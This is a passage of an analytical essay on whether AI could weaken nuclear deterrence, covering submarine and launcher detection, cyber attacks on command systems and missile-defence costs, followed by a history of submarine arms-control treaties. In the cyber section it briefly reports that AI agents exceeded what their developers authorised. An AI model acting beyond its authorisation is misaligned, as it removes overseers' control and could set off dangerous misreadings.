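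The danger is greater for Russia and China than for the United States. American submarines can roam tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, and Stefanick writes that their safety depends on making even the initial search impractical. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier for American attack submarines to detect and must leave ports close to American allies, so both countries keep them in defended waters near home, called bastions. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, without modern AI. A modest improvement in sonar processing could therefore matter little for an American submarine in mid-ocean but a good deal for a noisier Chinese one that has just left port.

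Some researchers are more worried than Sanchez. An article from City St George's, University of London, describes a method for turning the optical fibres in undersea internet cables into vibration sensors. A single transoceanic cable could in principle work as an enormous microphone. The article also predicts that navies will build large numbers of cheap uncrewed surface vessels with sonar, radar and magnetic sensors. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is more doubtful about underwater drones. They have little room for batteries and equipment, and communicating through water is difficult. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors. China has a "Transparent Oceans" programme for monitoring the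 undersea environment, but Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission in March that public information about it is too limited for firm conclusions.

Warming oceans may make submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) modelled how warmer water changes the path of sound and found that detection ranges would shrink in most of the areas it covered.

Pimpale proposes getting around the limits of sonar by searching from space. A moving submarine can, in certain conditions, leave a surface wake that radar satellites can detect. LiDAR satellites could find even a stationary submarine, he writes, down to about 200 metres in clear weather. CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* gives the same present limit, though some researchers project 500 metres. Pimpale treats these as known technologies that cost too much, whereas Sanchez thinks that using them from space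 would require technical leaps. Sanchez is more convincing, because cheaper satellites would let a state buy more of them but would not help LiDAR see deeper or through clouds. Pimpale also accepts that satellites would reveal a submarine only temporarily and that underwater drones would then have to follow it, which brings back the difficulties that Horowitz describes.

Sanchez's forecast has two weak points. He could assess only unclassified results, and navies do not publish their best ones. He also looks decades ahead, and AI could speed up the research in that time. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines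 had gone on its first deployment. They present the factor of ten as an assumption. Pimpale himself points out that AI stops accelerating research once experiments become the bottleneck, and new ways of detecting submarines need trials at sea. Still, a navy that builds submarines to serve for decades can't dismiss the scenario.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks, while the United States, Britain and France do not. In peacetime the trucks mostly sit in garrisons whose locations an attacker knows. During an alert they scatter, hide under bridges and netting or in tunnels, and move in short bursts.

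AI suits the search for launchers better than the search for submarines. Winter-Levy notes that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. Image recognition is a proven use of AI, and developers could train a model on photographs of the launchers, including those China parades through Beijing. Winter-Levy thinks AI could reduce the area an attacker has to search, and perhaps the area it has to strike, by orders of magnitude.

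After a satellite spots a truck carrying a missile launcher, the truck keeps moving while the attacker analyses the image, sends the coordinates and waits for its own missile to arrive. If analysis takes 20 minutes and the missile's flight takes 10, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where the satellite saw it, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the area falls to about 380 square kilometres. Both figures are too high, because real trucks need roads or firm ground. Doubling the truck's speed would quadruple the area. Lalwani and Winter-Levy list making launchers faster among several cheap countermeasures, along with nets over roads and decoy vehicles. In a crisis, the defender could also destroy or blind satellites to create gaps in coverage, although the attacker might take that for the opening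 of a war.

An attacker could avoid the delay by watching every launcher continuously with drones or a dense satellite network. Horowitz doubts that any state could track all the launchers across a large country and strike them all at once while the defender was trying to hide them. He thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate.

Pimpale avoids much of this problem by focusing on a surprise attack in peacetime, which he considers the most technically feasible kind because the launchers are then in their garrisons and only a handful of submarines are at sea. But the attacker would not be acting out of fear of an imminent strike, so this scenario falls outside crisis stability as Acton defines it. In a crisis, the defender will normally have dispersed its launchers already, which makes an attack much harder. The peacetime scenario could still influence a later crisis,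 because a government that thought it plausible might keep its missiles dispersed and ready to fire at all times.

### Destroying silos

An attacker already knows where the silos are. Destroying one takes something close to a direct hit, and the missile inside can be launched faster than any other nuclear weapon. AI adds least here, because accurate missiles threatened silos long before AI did. Pimpale cites a secret 1983 American study that found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. A silo's main protection today is its owner's ability to fire before the attacking warhead lands, so the success of an attack depends heavily on the owner's warning and command systems.

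Better guidance could also make a first strike look more worthwhile by reducing the number of people it would kill. The distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows roughly with the cube root of its power, so a warhead that lands ten times closer can be a thousand times weaker. Pimpale argues that aiming errors of a few metres would allow very small warheads with little or no fallout, and that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. He thinks leaders would find such a strike easier to contemplate. His estimate includes only deaths from the attacker's own warheads and applies only if the strike works. If a single submarine survived and fired, millions could die on the attacker's side.

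### Disabling command and control

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyber attack perhaps the most plausible way to stop a nuclear response. An AI-guided missile can't reach a command bunker 700 metres underground, but a cyber attack could reach the digital networks that connect leaders to their weapons. AI has also become good at finding flaws in software, as Pimpale says Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, demonstrates. He still thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to take over a launch-on-warning system outright, and expects attackers to try to confuse operators, delay them or reduce their confidence in what they see.

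The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures this kind of skill with a simulated 32-step network attack. A model that completes every step has shown that it can carry out a long intrusion from beginning to end. This is a serious capability, but completing the simulation does not show that the model could disable a nuclear network.

A nuclear command system consists of many networks, and some of its links work independently of the others. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). An attacker would have to silence enough of them at once and keep them silent until its missiles landed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that even after an attack killed much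 of the line of succession and shut down the internet, hardened satellites and airborne command posts could still pass on an order. Such an attack would gain the attacker minutes or hours at most, according to the essay. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that nobody can rehearse a malware campaign against a rival's real command system, whereas a tester using a simulated network can run the attack again after a failure.

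An attacker that cut off an enemy's leaders from their forces might also set off the retaliation it hoped to prevent. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it.

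A short delay is therefore a more realistic danger than a complete shutdown. It might still be enough if the attacking missiles were fast and the defender relied on launching its silo missiles before they were hit. It would matter much less to a country with submarines that could fire a day later.

Attacks on networks can also be misread, whether or not they work. During 2026, AI developers disclosed cases in which their agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, went beyond what the developers had authorised. A government that discovers an intruder in its warning network may therefore be unable to tell whether a rival has ordered an attack or an agent sent to collect intelligence has gone further than anyone intended. The rival might not know either, at least for the first few hours, and its denials would sound the same whether or not it had ordered an attack. Many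 countries also run conventional and nuclear forces over shared networks, so an intrusion aimed at tanks and aircraft could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Pimpale's argument about cost is clearest for missile defence. The cost-exchange ratio compares the price of one more weapon with the price of neutralising it. In his example, a country can add a missile to its retaliatory force for $1 million, while its rival needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. The rival would have to spend ten times as much to keep up. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, stopping each missile would cost a tenth as much as building it. A country could then build defences faster than its rival could afford to overwhelm them.

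The example assumes one interceptor for each missile. Pimpale reports that the United States now has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If misses are independent, a defender needs four interceptors for a 96 per cent chance of stopping one warhead, so 44 would be enough for about 11 warheads. A missile may also release several warheads and decoys, which many interceptors can't tell apart. The table gives the cost of stopping one $1 million missile under each assumption.

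| Price of an interceptor | One per missile | Four per missile | Four for each of ten warheads or decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $40 million | $400 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $4 million | $40 million |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $4 million |

*Cost of stopping a $1 million missile (illustrative; the cost of adding warheads and decoys is left out).*

With ten objects to hit, the defender spends more than the attacker even at the lowest price. Interceptors in space could avoid this by hitting the missile soon after launch, before it releases those objects. Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors, which would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each or $10 billion at $100,000 each. But satellites circle the Earth, so only a small fraction are within reach of any launch site at a given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that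 reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors, and many times that for a missile that climbs faster. At 1,600 per missile, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one region.

To estimate how far AI could reduce the price, Pimpale examines the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Both consist mostly of intellectual work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the cost of producing what they sell. If AI eliminated the first two categories entirely, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three, well short of the tenfold reduction he forecasts. A tenfold reduction would require similar savings in production and among suppliers, which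 could happen for some parts. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its components may be worth a few thousand. Even then, a tenfold saving on a $10 million interceptor would bring the exchange only to $1 million against $1 million, and the reversed ratio he describes would require a hundredfold saving.

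The example also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If both countries use AI to halve their costs, the ratio does not change. Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China in AI by about seven months, and thinks that a state would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead to build what a disarming strike requires. China could make much progress in that time. He thinks that secrecy and the use of AI to develop better AI may widen the gap. This is possible, but his conclusion depends on it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* judges that even winning the AI race would probably not let the United States disarm China, which has its own AI industry. It considers Russia, which has almost none, more exposed over the long run.

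A defence of this size would also be hard to hide. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years to build, an estimate the essay calls generous. A rival could use that time to add warheads or to build weapons that do not travel through space, such as nuclear torpedoes.

### Less time to decide

Leaders under attack have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled controls to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut that to less than 10 minutes. Pimpale describes a similar threat from submarine missiles fired on a low path, which could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. He thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a reply.

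If warheads would arrive before leaders can decide how to respond, a state that depends on vulnerable missiles has to make part of the decision in advance. It can launch on weaker evidence, such as one sensor's report instead of two, but this makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. It can authorize commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital, but this gives a frightened officer the power to start a war. It can also let a machine take over some of the steps.

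AI may leave governments less time to decide, even without faster missiles. Horowitz argues that AI could speed up conventional war so much that a government would fear losing before it had time to think about its nuclear weapons. It might then prepare to launch on warning or delegate authority. People who have to decide quickly also rely more on snap judgement and may leave more of the decision to an algorithm.

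The same technology could also make a first strike less likely. Software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time, including time to check whether the warning was a mistake. But developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are no real ones to learn from, and an adversary might try to deceive it.

Horowitz mainly argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike force will determine which of these paths it takes. A government that is sure its submarines will survive can wait out a doubtful warning and has little to gain from an automated system that is fast but unreliable, but one that fears losing everything in the first ten minutes may accept the unreliability. He finds this consistent with American reluctance to bring AI into central nuclear functions and with Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo.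 He suggests that North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted by such systems than countries with more secure forces. He also expects the danger to be greatest early on, when users trust a new system more than it deserves.

He admits there is not yet enough evidence to test this. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decisions. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from China's armed forces, which found none about nuclear decisions. These facts are reassuring about present plans, but they are little guide to what a government would do if it lost confidence in its submarines. If Horowitz is right, better tracking would make the victim's forces easier to destroy and also push the victim towards warning and launch systems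 that are more likely to fail.

### What governments may come to believe

The evidence is strongest that AI can speed up the search for mobile launchers, because it already does this sort of image analysis well. However, nobody has shown that a state could track and hit a whole dispersed force. The evidence is next strongest for cyber attack, where models have shown skill at finding flaws, but not against anything resembling a complete nuclear command system. For submarines, there is published evidence that AI modestly improves passive sonar. Silos were vulnerable before modern AI, and there is little evidence that AI would make much difference. The case that AI could make mass interception cheap or find submarines from space rests mostly on forecasts of research costs in the 2030s.

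An attacker would need most of these capabilities to work together, and could not test the combination beforehand. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president who was told an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it, or risk the country on it. Their doubt seems right in peacetime, but it is less reassuring in a crisis, when a president may expect to be struck first by waiting.

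An attacker that cannot test a first strike in advance has a reason to hesitate, because it needs to be almost certain of success. But the defender cannot prove that the strike would fail, and may react to a much smaller chance that it would work.

Judging a rival's AI is also harder than counting its ships or missiles, because an observer can estimate the size of its data centres but not how well its models would perform in war. AI Frontiers recalls the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead. They made those errors about weapons that a spy plane could photograph. Winter-Levy points out that a rival could watch a new constellation of satellites go up and prepare for it, but might not know about a breakthrough in the software that reads images from existing satellites. For the same reason, a rival could suspect a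 breakthrough that had not happened.

Governments also have to act on forecasts because nuclear forces take a long time to build. A navy designing a submarine today has to guess what sensors will be able to do in the 2050s. Pimpale expects that if major powers come to believe AI may weaken their deterrents, they will enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, contest one another's satellites and target their rivals' chip and AI industries, all before anyone has built the systems they fear. He also argues that disrupting a rival's AI programme, for instance by sabotaging model training, would work only if done early. A government that accepts this argument has a reason to act years before it could know whether the forecast was right.

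## How have treaties limited submarines?

Governments have tried to limit submarines by treaty since the end of the First World War. A government can watch a rival's shipyards but not its submarines on patrol, so these attempts show what a limit can achieve when each side sees only part of the other's forces.

### Between the world wars

When five naval powers met in Washington in November 1921, Britain wanted to abolish submarines, which had nearly won Germany control of the seas in the First World War. As Douglas recounts in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, the British offered to scrap their whole submarine fleet of 80,000 tons if the other powers did the same, but none agreed. The French delegates called the submarine an excellent defence for a country with few battleships. One American captain had already warned his superiors that Britain naturally wanted to outlaw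 a weapon that challenged its supremacy.

Attempts to cap submarines also failed. The United States first proposed limits of 90,000 tons each for itself and Britain and 54,000 tons for Japan. Lord Lee, who headed the British Admiralty, calculated that these limits would let every major navy expand. The two delegations then found that the British had been using a submarine's displacement on the surface, while the Americans had been using the larger figure for a submerged boat.

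According to *Great Powers Submarine Tonnage* in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, the second American proposal would have limited the United States and Britain to 60,000 tons of submarines each and the other countries to their existing levels, which for France meant 31,391 tons. Britain accepted, but France insisted on 90,000 tons, almost three times what it had. France had just agreed to a battleship fleet a third the size of Britain's and wanted submarines to make up for it. Britain replied that it would then accept no limit on the ships that hunt submarines. The conference ended in February 1922 with caps on battleships and aircraft carriers but none on submarines.

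Article 16 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (1930), signed in London, limited the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan to 52,700 tons of submarines each. Submarines were the only category in that article's table in which Japan had parity, as it had to accept less than the other two in every class of cruiser and destroyer. France and Italy were not bound by the tonnage caps, but all five powers accepted a maximum of 2,000 tons for a single submarine, with three larger boats allowed per navy. The treaty defined a submarine's tonnage as its displacement on the surface, fully equipped but without fuel or ballast water. Each government had to inform the others within a month of starting or completing a boat and report its size and largest gun, but none had a right to inspect another's boats.

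The cap's late deadline and an escape clause weakened it. The three navies did not have to get down to 52,700 tons until 31 December 1936, the day the treaty's numerical limits expired, although the treaty restricted new construction before then. The escape clause let any of the three build more if construction by an outside power threatened its security, and the other two could then expand in proportion. Japan came to want equality in every type of ship, and its delegates walked out of the next London conference on 15 January 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute describes the walkout as the beginning of the end for naval arms limitation.

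Governments also negotiated rules on how submarines could attack merchant ships. At Washington, the American delegate Elihu Root drafted a treaty to stop submarines from sinking merchant ships, but France never ratified it and it never took effect. The 1930 treaty included a milder rule, with no expiry date. If a merchant ship obeyed an order to stop, a submarine had to put its passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking it, and lifeboats on the open sea did not count. Germany accepted this rule too. In June 1935, the British naval minister told Parliament that Germany had agreed "never again" to resort to unrestricted submarine warfare (Hansard, 1935). Another 37 countries had joined the 11 original signatories by July 1938 (Hansard, 1938).

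The rule collapsed once war began in 1939. To obey it, a submarine had to surface, give warning and take care of the merchant ship's crew, which exposed the submarine to attack by even a lightly armed ship. Britain armed its merchant ships, told them to report submarines and, within a month, ordered them to ram submarines when they could. Germany declared zones in which its submarines sank neutral ships without warning. The United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from the day it entered the war. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rule. But the tribunal did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because of what the British and American navies had done, according to the judgment reproduced on the history website PHDN.

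Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from such cases that complete bans have held better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. They think the complicated Soviet–American treaties of the Cold War worked better because the treaties needed only two parties and restricted what each could build in peacetime.

A limit intended to calm a crisis has to hold when the temptation to break it is strongest, which favours limits on what states build over rules on how they use it. A submarine captain can break a rule on use in an afternoon, when he might lose his boat by obeying it. A navy that wants to exceed a cap needs years of work in shipyards that its rivals can watch, and Japan's walkout gave them almost a year's notice. The interwar record supports this only loosely, since the limits on numbers lapsed before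 a war could test them.

In a later essay for the Naval Submarine League, Douglas concluded that states disarm only to the extent that their relative strength stays about the same. The United States was willing to accept the abolition of submarines in 1919, opposed it in 1921 and supported it in 1930, by which time Japan had replaced Britain as its most likely enemy.

### The SALT I ceilings

The United States and the Soviet Union returned to numerical limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. In May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the *Interim Agreement* (1972), which limited offensive missiles for five years.

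Article III of the *Interim Agreement* froze submarine launch tubes and modern missile submarines at the number in service or under construction on the day of signature, but allowed more as replacements for older launchers. The first two articles barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based missiles after 1 July 1972 and from converting launchers for light or old missiles to hold heavy new ones. A protocol gives the figures for submarines, and the official American commentary gives those for land-based missiles.

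| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for long-range land missiles, 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

*What the SALT I Interim Agreement allowed. The Soviet land figure is an American estimate and includes launchers under construction.*

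Neither side could use the gap between its starting level and its ceiling to increase its total number of launchers. To go from 656 submarine tubes to 710, the United States had to dismantle 54 older launchers on land, which kept its total at 1,710. The Soviet Union could add 210 tubes only by giving up 210 older launchers, either on land or on older submarines. Whenever a side swapped a land missile for one at sea, it replaced a weapon at a known location with one that could hide. The agreement therefore contributed to crisis stability without reducing the total number of launchers, because it steered both sides towards the weapons that were hardest to destroy in a first strike.

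Article IV let both sides modernise their missiles. Article V covered verification, and Article VI sent disputes to a joint commission. Article VII committed both governments to further talks. Under Article VIII, either could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The agreement provided no penalty for a violation, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes in *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, so each side complied mainly because the other might otherwise stop. That incentive outlasted the agreement, which expired in 1977. Shortly before it expired, Washington announced that it would keep observing the limits if Moscow did, and Moscow made a similar announcement two days later.

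The limits were reciprocal because both governments accepted the same rule, under which each could keep its existing launchers and replace old ones with new ones. Their ceilings differed because they started with different forces. The United States could accept fewer missile launchers partly because it had more bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not count.

The Soviet government gave a different reason for its higher ceiling. Its chief delegate, Vladimir Semenov, pointed out that America's NATO allies had missile submarines too. By his count, the alliance could have up to 50 boats with 800 launchers, and he claimed the right to build more if the allies exceeded their share. He added that the higher ceiling made up for only part of the American advantage, above all the use of submarine bases abroad. The American delegate, Gerard Smith, rejected the argument, and rejected it again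 when Semenov repeated it on the day of signature. The two governments signed without agreeing on why the numbers were acceptable.

Unequal limits were harder to defend at home. When Congress approved the agreement, it asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. A legislator could see a US ceiling of 710 and a Soviet ceiling of 950 as a defeat, even if a negotiator thought the lower ceiling was a fair exchange for having no limit on another weapon.

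### How each side counted hidden vessels

Neither side could inspect the other's submarines. Under Article V, each relied on its national technical means, chiefly satellite photographs. This was workable because a missile submarine takes years to build in one of a few large shipyards, then lies at a quay while workers fit it out. Its missile hatches run along the deck, where a satellite can photograph them.

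The negotiators counted launch tubes rather than missiles because a photograph of a closed hatch cannot show whether the tube is loaded. A modern missile counted against the ceiling whatever type of submarine carried it, so a navy could not avoid the limit by switching submarines. When a country replaced old launchers with a new submarine, it had to start dismantling the old launchers once the submarine began sea trials, which the other side had a good chance of seeing.

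Article V also prohibited interference with the other side's satellites and deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The American delegation stressed that the ban on concealment covered submarines at their berths or fitting out. But neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so a yard that already worked under a roof could go on doing so.

One government can thus count another's submarines in port without being able to find them at sea. Counting them requires seeing each boat once, at any time over many months, while an attacker needs to know where all of them are at the same moment. If satellites photograph each of 40 submarines in port during a year, the count is complete, but it doesn't help an attacker find the 25 that are on patrol today.

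Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who point out that with many weapons, the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses for the other side to exploit. Submarines largely avoid this problem, though not completely. An attacker with an accurate count knows how many boats it has to find, so it can tell when it has found them all. That could matter to a navy that can find nearly all of them, but it helps little if the navy can find hardly any.

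Mobile land missiles also survive by hiding, but the negotiators left them out of SALT I. The United States wanted to ban them because limits on them would be hard to verify, and the Soviet Union replied that a freeze should not cover weapons neither side yet had. A rival can count hidden weapons if they have to pass through a place it can watch. Submarines spend years at a quay, where they can be counted, but a launcher truck can leave a factory under a tarpaulin and go into a garage.

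### More warheads on each missile

The SALT I ceilings did not restrict warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, both sides remained free to install multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. If every missile in 710 tubes carried ten warheads instead of one, the fleet would have 7,100 warheads with no more tubes or submarines. The negotiators had capped what satellites could see, and the competition shifted to warheads, which were hidden inside the missile's nose cone.

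Multiple warheads did the most harm to crisis stability on land, where one attacking missile could now threaten several silos and a silo holding a ten-warhead missile was a more valuable target. The effect at sea was mixed. Each surviving submarine could do far more damage in retaliation, but a navy needed fewer submarines to carry a given number of warheads.

Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate SALT I as national security adviser, based an objection to lower ceilings on this second effect. His 1983 essay in Time, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, examined the proposal President Ronald Reagan had announced at Eureka College the year before, which would have limited each side to between 2,500 and 3,000 warheads at sea. Kissinger calculated that the United States would then have to cut its fleet to 15 missile submarines or fewer, with at most ten at sea at once, compared with 25 to 30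 at the time. The SALT protocol allowed 44 missile submarines, though he gave the figure as 42. He called it "the supreme irony" that arms control would leave American forces more exposed if anti-submarine warfare improved, which he thought probable.

The arithmetic supports him if submarine hunting becomes very effective. If an attacker had the earlier example's 0.9 chance of destroying each boat, cutting the number at sea from 27 to ten would lower the chance that at least one survived from about 94 per cent to 65 per cent. If the chance of destroying each boat were only 0.5, the cut would hardly matter.

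Defenders of the ceilings argue that a limit on warheads does not fix the number of submarines. A navy can spread 3,000 warheads over 15 submarines at 200 each or over 30 at 100 each, and it chooses the smaller fleet mainly because submarines are expensive. Budgets can also concentrate warheads on fewer submarines without a treaty. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class boats, which is fewer than Kissinger feared, and no treaty required that number. Defenders add that ceilings on land-based warheads reduce what a first strike can destroy, and that missile submarines in the open ocean remain very hard to find more than forty years after Kissinger wrote.

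Kissinger proposed that both sides eliminate multiple warheads over about ten years and keep a small number of single-warhead missiles, perhaps as few as 500, in silos or on mobile launchers. The total would be the lowest at which neither side could hide a violation large enough to matter. His point about concentration is sound, so negotiators should judge a ceiling by how many separate targets it leaves as well as by how many warheads. Concentration would also become a more serious problem if submarine hunting improved, since these ceilings did not restrict it.

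### From START to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union needed more than satellites to limit warheads, because satellites couldn't see inside missiles. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, treated any missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them. Each side could apply this rule by watching the other's test flights.

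The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many an individual missile held. Inspectors could visit submarine bases and check that a chosen missile carried no more than its assigned number. New START, which took effect in 2011, instead counted the warheads on each deployed missile. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, under its counting rules, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

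New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year across all types of site. At a submarine base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile in port carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it and showed them the warheads under covers that concealed their design. Inspectors could examine submarines on patrol only after they returned to port. Each government could therefore learn a good deal about what the other's submarines carried without learning where those submarines were on patrol.

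This system broke down in stages. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and did not resume. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty, citing problems with how it was being carried out, among other grievances, according to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026). In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that President Donald Trump told a journalist the offer sounded like a good idea, but apparently never formally replied.

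New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending its caps on the weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy on missiles, bombers and submarines, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The same day, Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found that no negotiations were under way. On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said he knew of no informal agreement to keep to the old limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. The United States and the Soviet Union had kept an expired agreement going in 1977 by each making an announcement, but only Russia offered to do the same in 2026.

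Warheads are the most immediate concern, because a state can add them to existing missiles much faster than it can build submarines. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States began expanding its deployed arsenal. Satellites are poorly suited to detecting this form of breakout, since a submarine looks the same from above whether its missiles carry four warheads or eight.

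### Verification without inspectors

Russia opposes intrusive inspections, so some analysts have looked for ways to verify limits without them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes "Cooperative Technical Means", in which each side helps the other monitor its forces by satellite. The United States and Russia would keep New START's central limits, resume notifications and data exchanges, and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Analysts would use satellite images, including radar images, to count silos, submarines in port and bombers at their bases. The governments could also mark mobile launchers and bombers so that analysts could tell them apart in the images.

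The proposal offers two ways to count warheads. The parties could agree to count every missile of a type as carrying a set number of warheads, as START did. Or they could open missiles and expose the re-entry vehicles when a satellite passes overhead. The satellite could not distinguish a real warhead from a decoy, but the number of re-entry vehicles it saw would be the maximum number of warheads on that missile. The plan could be a treaty or an informal political arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists thinks an informal arrangement might also attract China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan.

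The plan would probably work well for counting submarines and their launch tubes, which satellites were already doing in 1972 with much poorer cameras. It looks weaker for warheads. A display shows only what one missile carried on one day, so a navy that knew the date and the missile in advance could remove warheads beforehand and put them back afterwards. New START inspectors reduced this risk by arriving at short notice and choosing the missile themselves. A remote system would need a similar rule that lets the observing side choose which submarine in port opens which hatch and gives the crew too little time to change what is inside.

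## Why did no treaty limit the hunting of missile submarines?

*Anti-Submarine Warfare and "Arms Control"* (Tangredi, 1989) describes demands to abolish submarines or restrict their use as a staple of twentieth-century disarmament. In the early 1970s, a few American scientists proposed instead to leave missile submarines alone and restrict the forces that hunt them. SALT I had capped the submarines and their launch tubes but let both navies keep improving their ability to track them. A limit on hunting is the closest historical parallel to a cap on destabilising AI, because it would have restricted the means of finding retaliatory forces.

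No government ever adopted a treaty limiting the hunting of missile submarines. In *SSBN Survivability* (1982), Hayes, a US Navy officer writing as a new round of strategic arms talks began, examined five versions of the idea and judged the prospects for each remote.

### What the proposals would have restricted

The physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1972 and 1973 that each superpower's missile submarines have ocean sanctuaries that the other side's anti-submarine and underwater surveillance forces could not enter. He wanted the sanctuaries to be large compared with the range of a hunter's sensors and weapons, but clear of shipping lanes. During a conventional war, a missile submarine could reach its sanctuary safely by sailing on the surface or towing a buoy that sent out a special signal.

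The sanctuary's owner would have looked for intruders with its own aircraft and submarines. Brian McCue, who wrote a 1980 MIT thesis on the subject, pointed out that the side that wanted evidence of a violation would, unusually, be able to collect it easily. Hayes agreed about waters near the owner's coast, but thought the Soviet Navy had little chance of reliably detecting American intruders in the open ocean. Even a navy that found an intruder would struggle to prove it if the other government denied it.

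An enemy might also learn from a sanctuary which sea to attack. McCue calculated whether an enemy could use nuclear missiles to destroy every submarine in a sanctuary without locating any of them. He assumed that a one-megaton warhead would sink submarines within 3.5 nautical miles. Covering the Sea of Okhotsk, a likely Soviet sanctuary, would then take the equivalent of about 15,600 such warheads, including an allowance for overlap and inaccuracy. The entire American strategic arsenal was equivalent to about 4,300. Only inland waters such as the Caspian Sea or the Great Lakes were small enough for such an attack.

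In March 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that both sides withdraw their missile submarines from their extensive patrol areas and accept agreed limits on their cruises. The White House rejected this as self-serving, because American submarines would be more vulnerable with less ocean to hide in. The objection was fair, but it did not apply to Garwin's plan, which sounded similar but kept hunters out of a sanctuary without making the missile submarines stay inside.

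Garwin also proposed a ban on following missile submarines with active sonar. In 1973, two other American analysts, George Rathjens and Jack Ruina, had described the danger that attack submarines, armed with torpedoes for use against ships and other submarines, might detect every missile submarine as it left port or passed through a strait, follow it, and sink it on command. A tracker using active sonar would have to send out pulses from a few hundred to a few thousand metres away, so the crew it was following would know that someone was breaking the ban.

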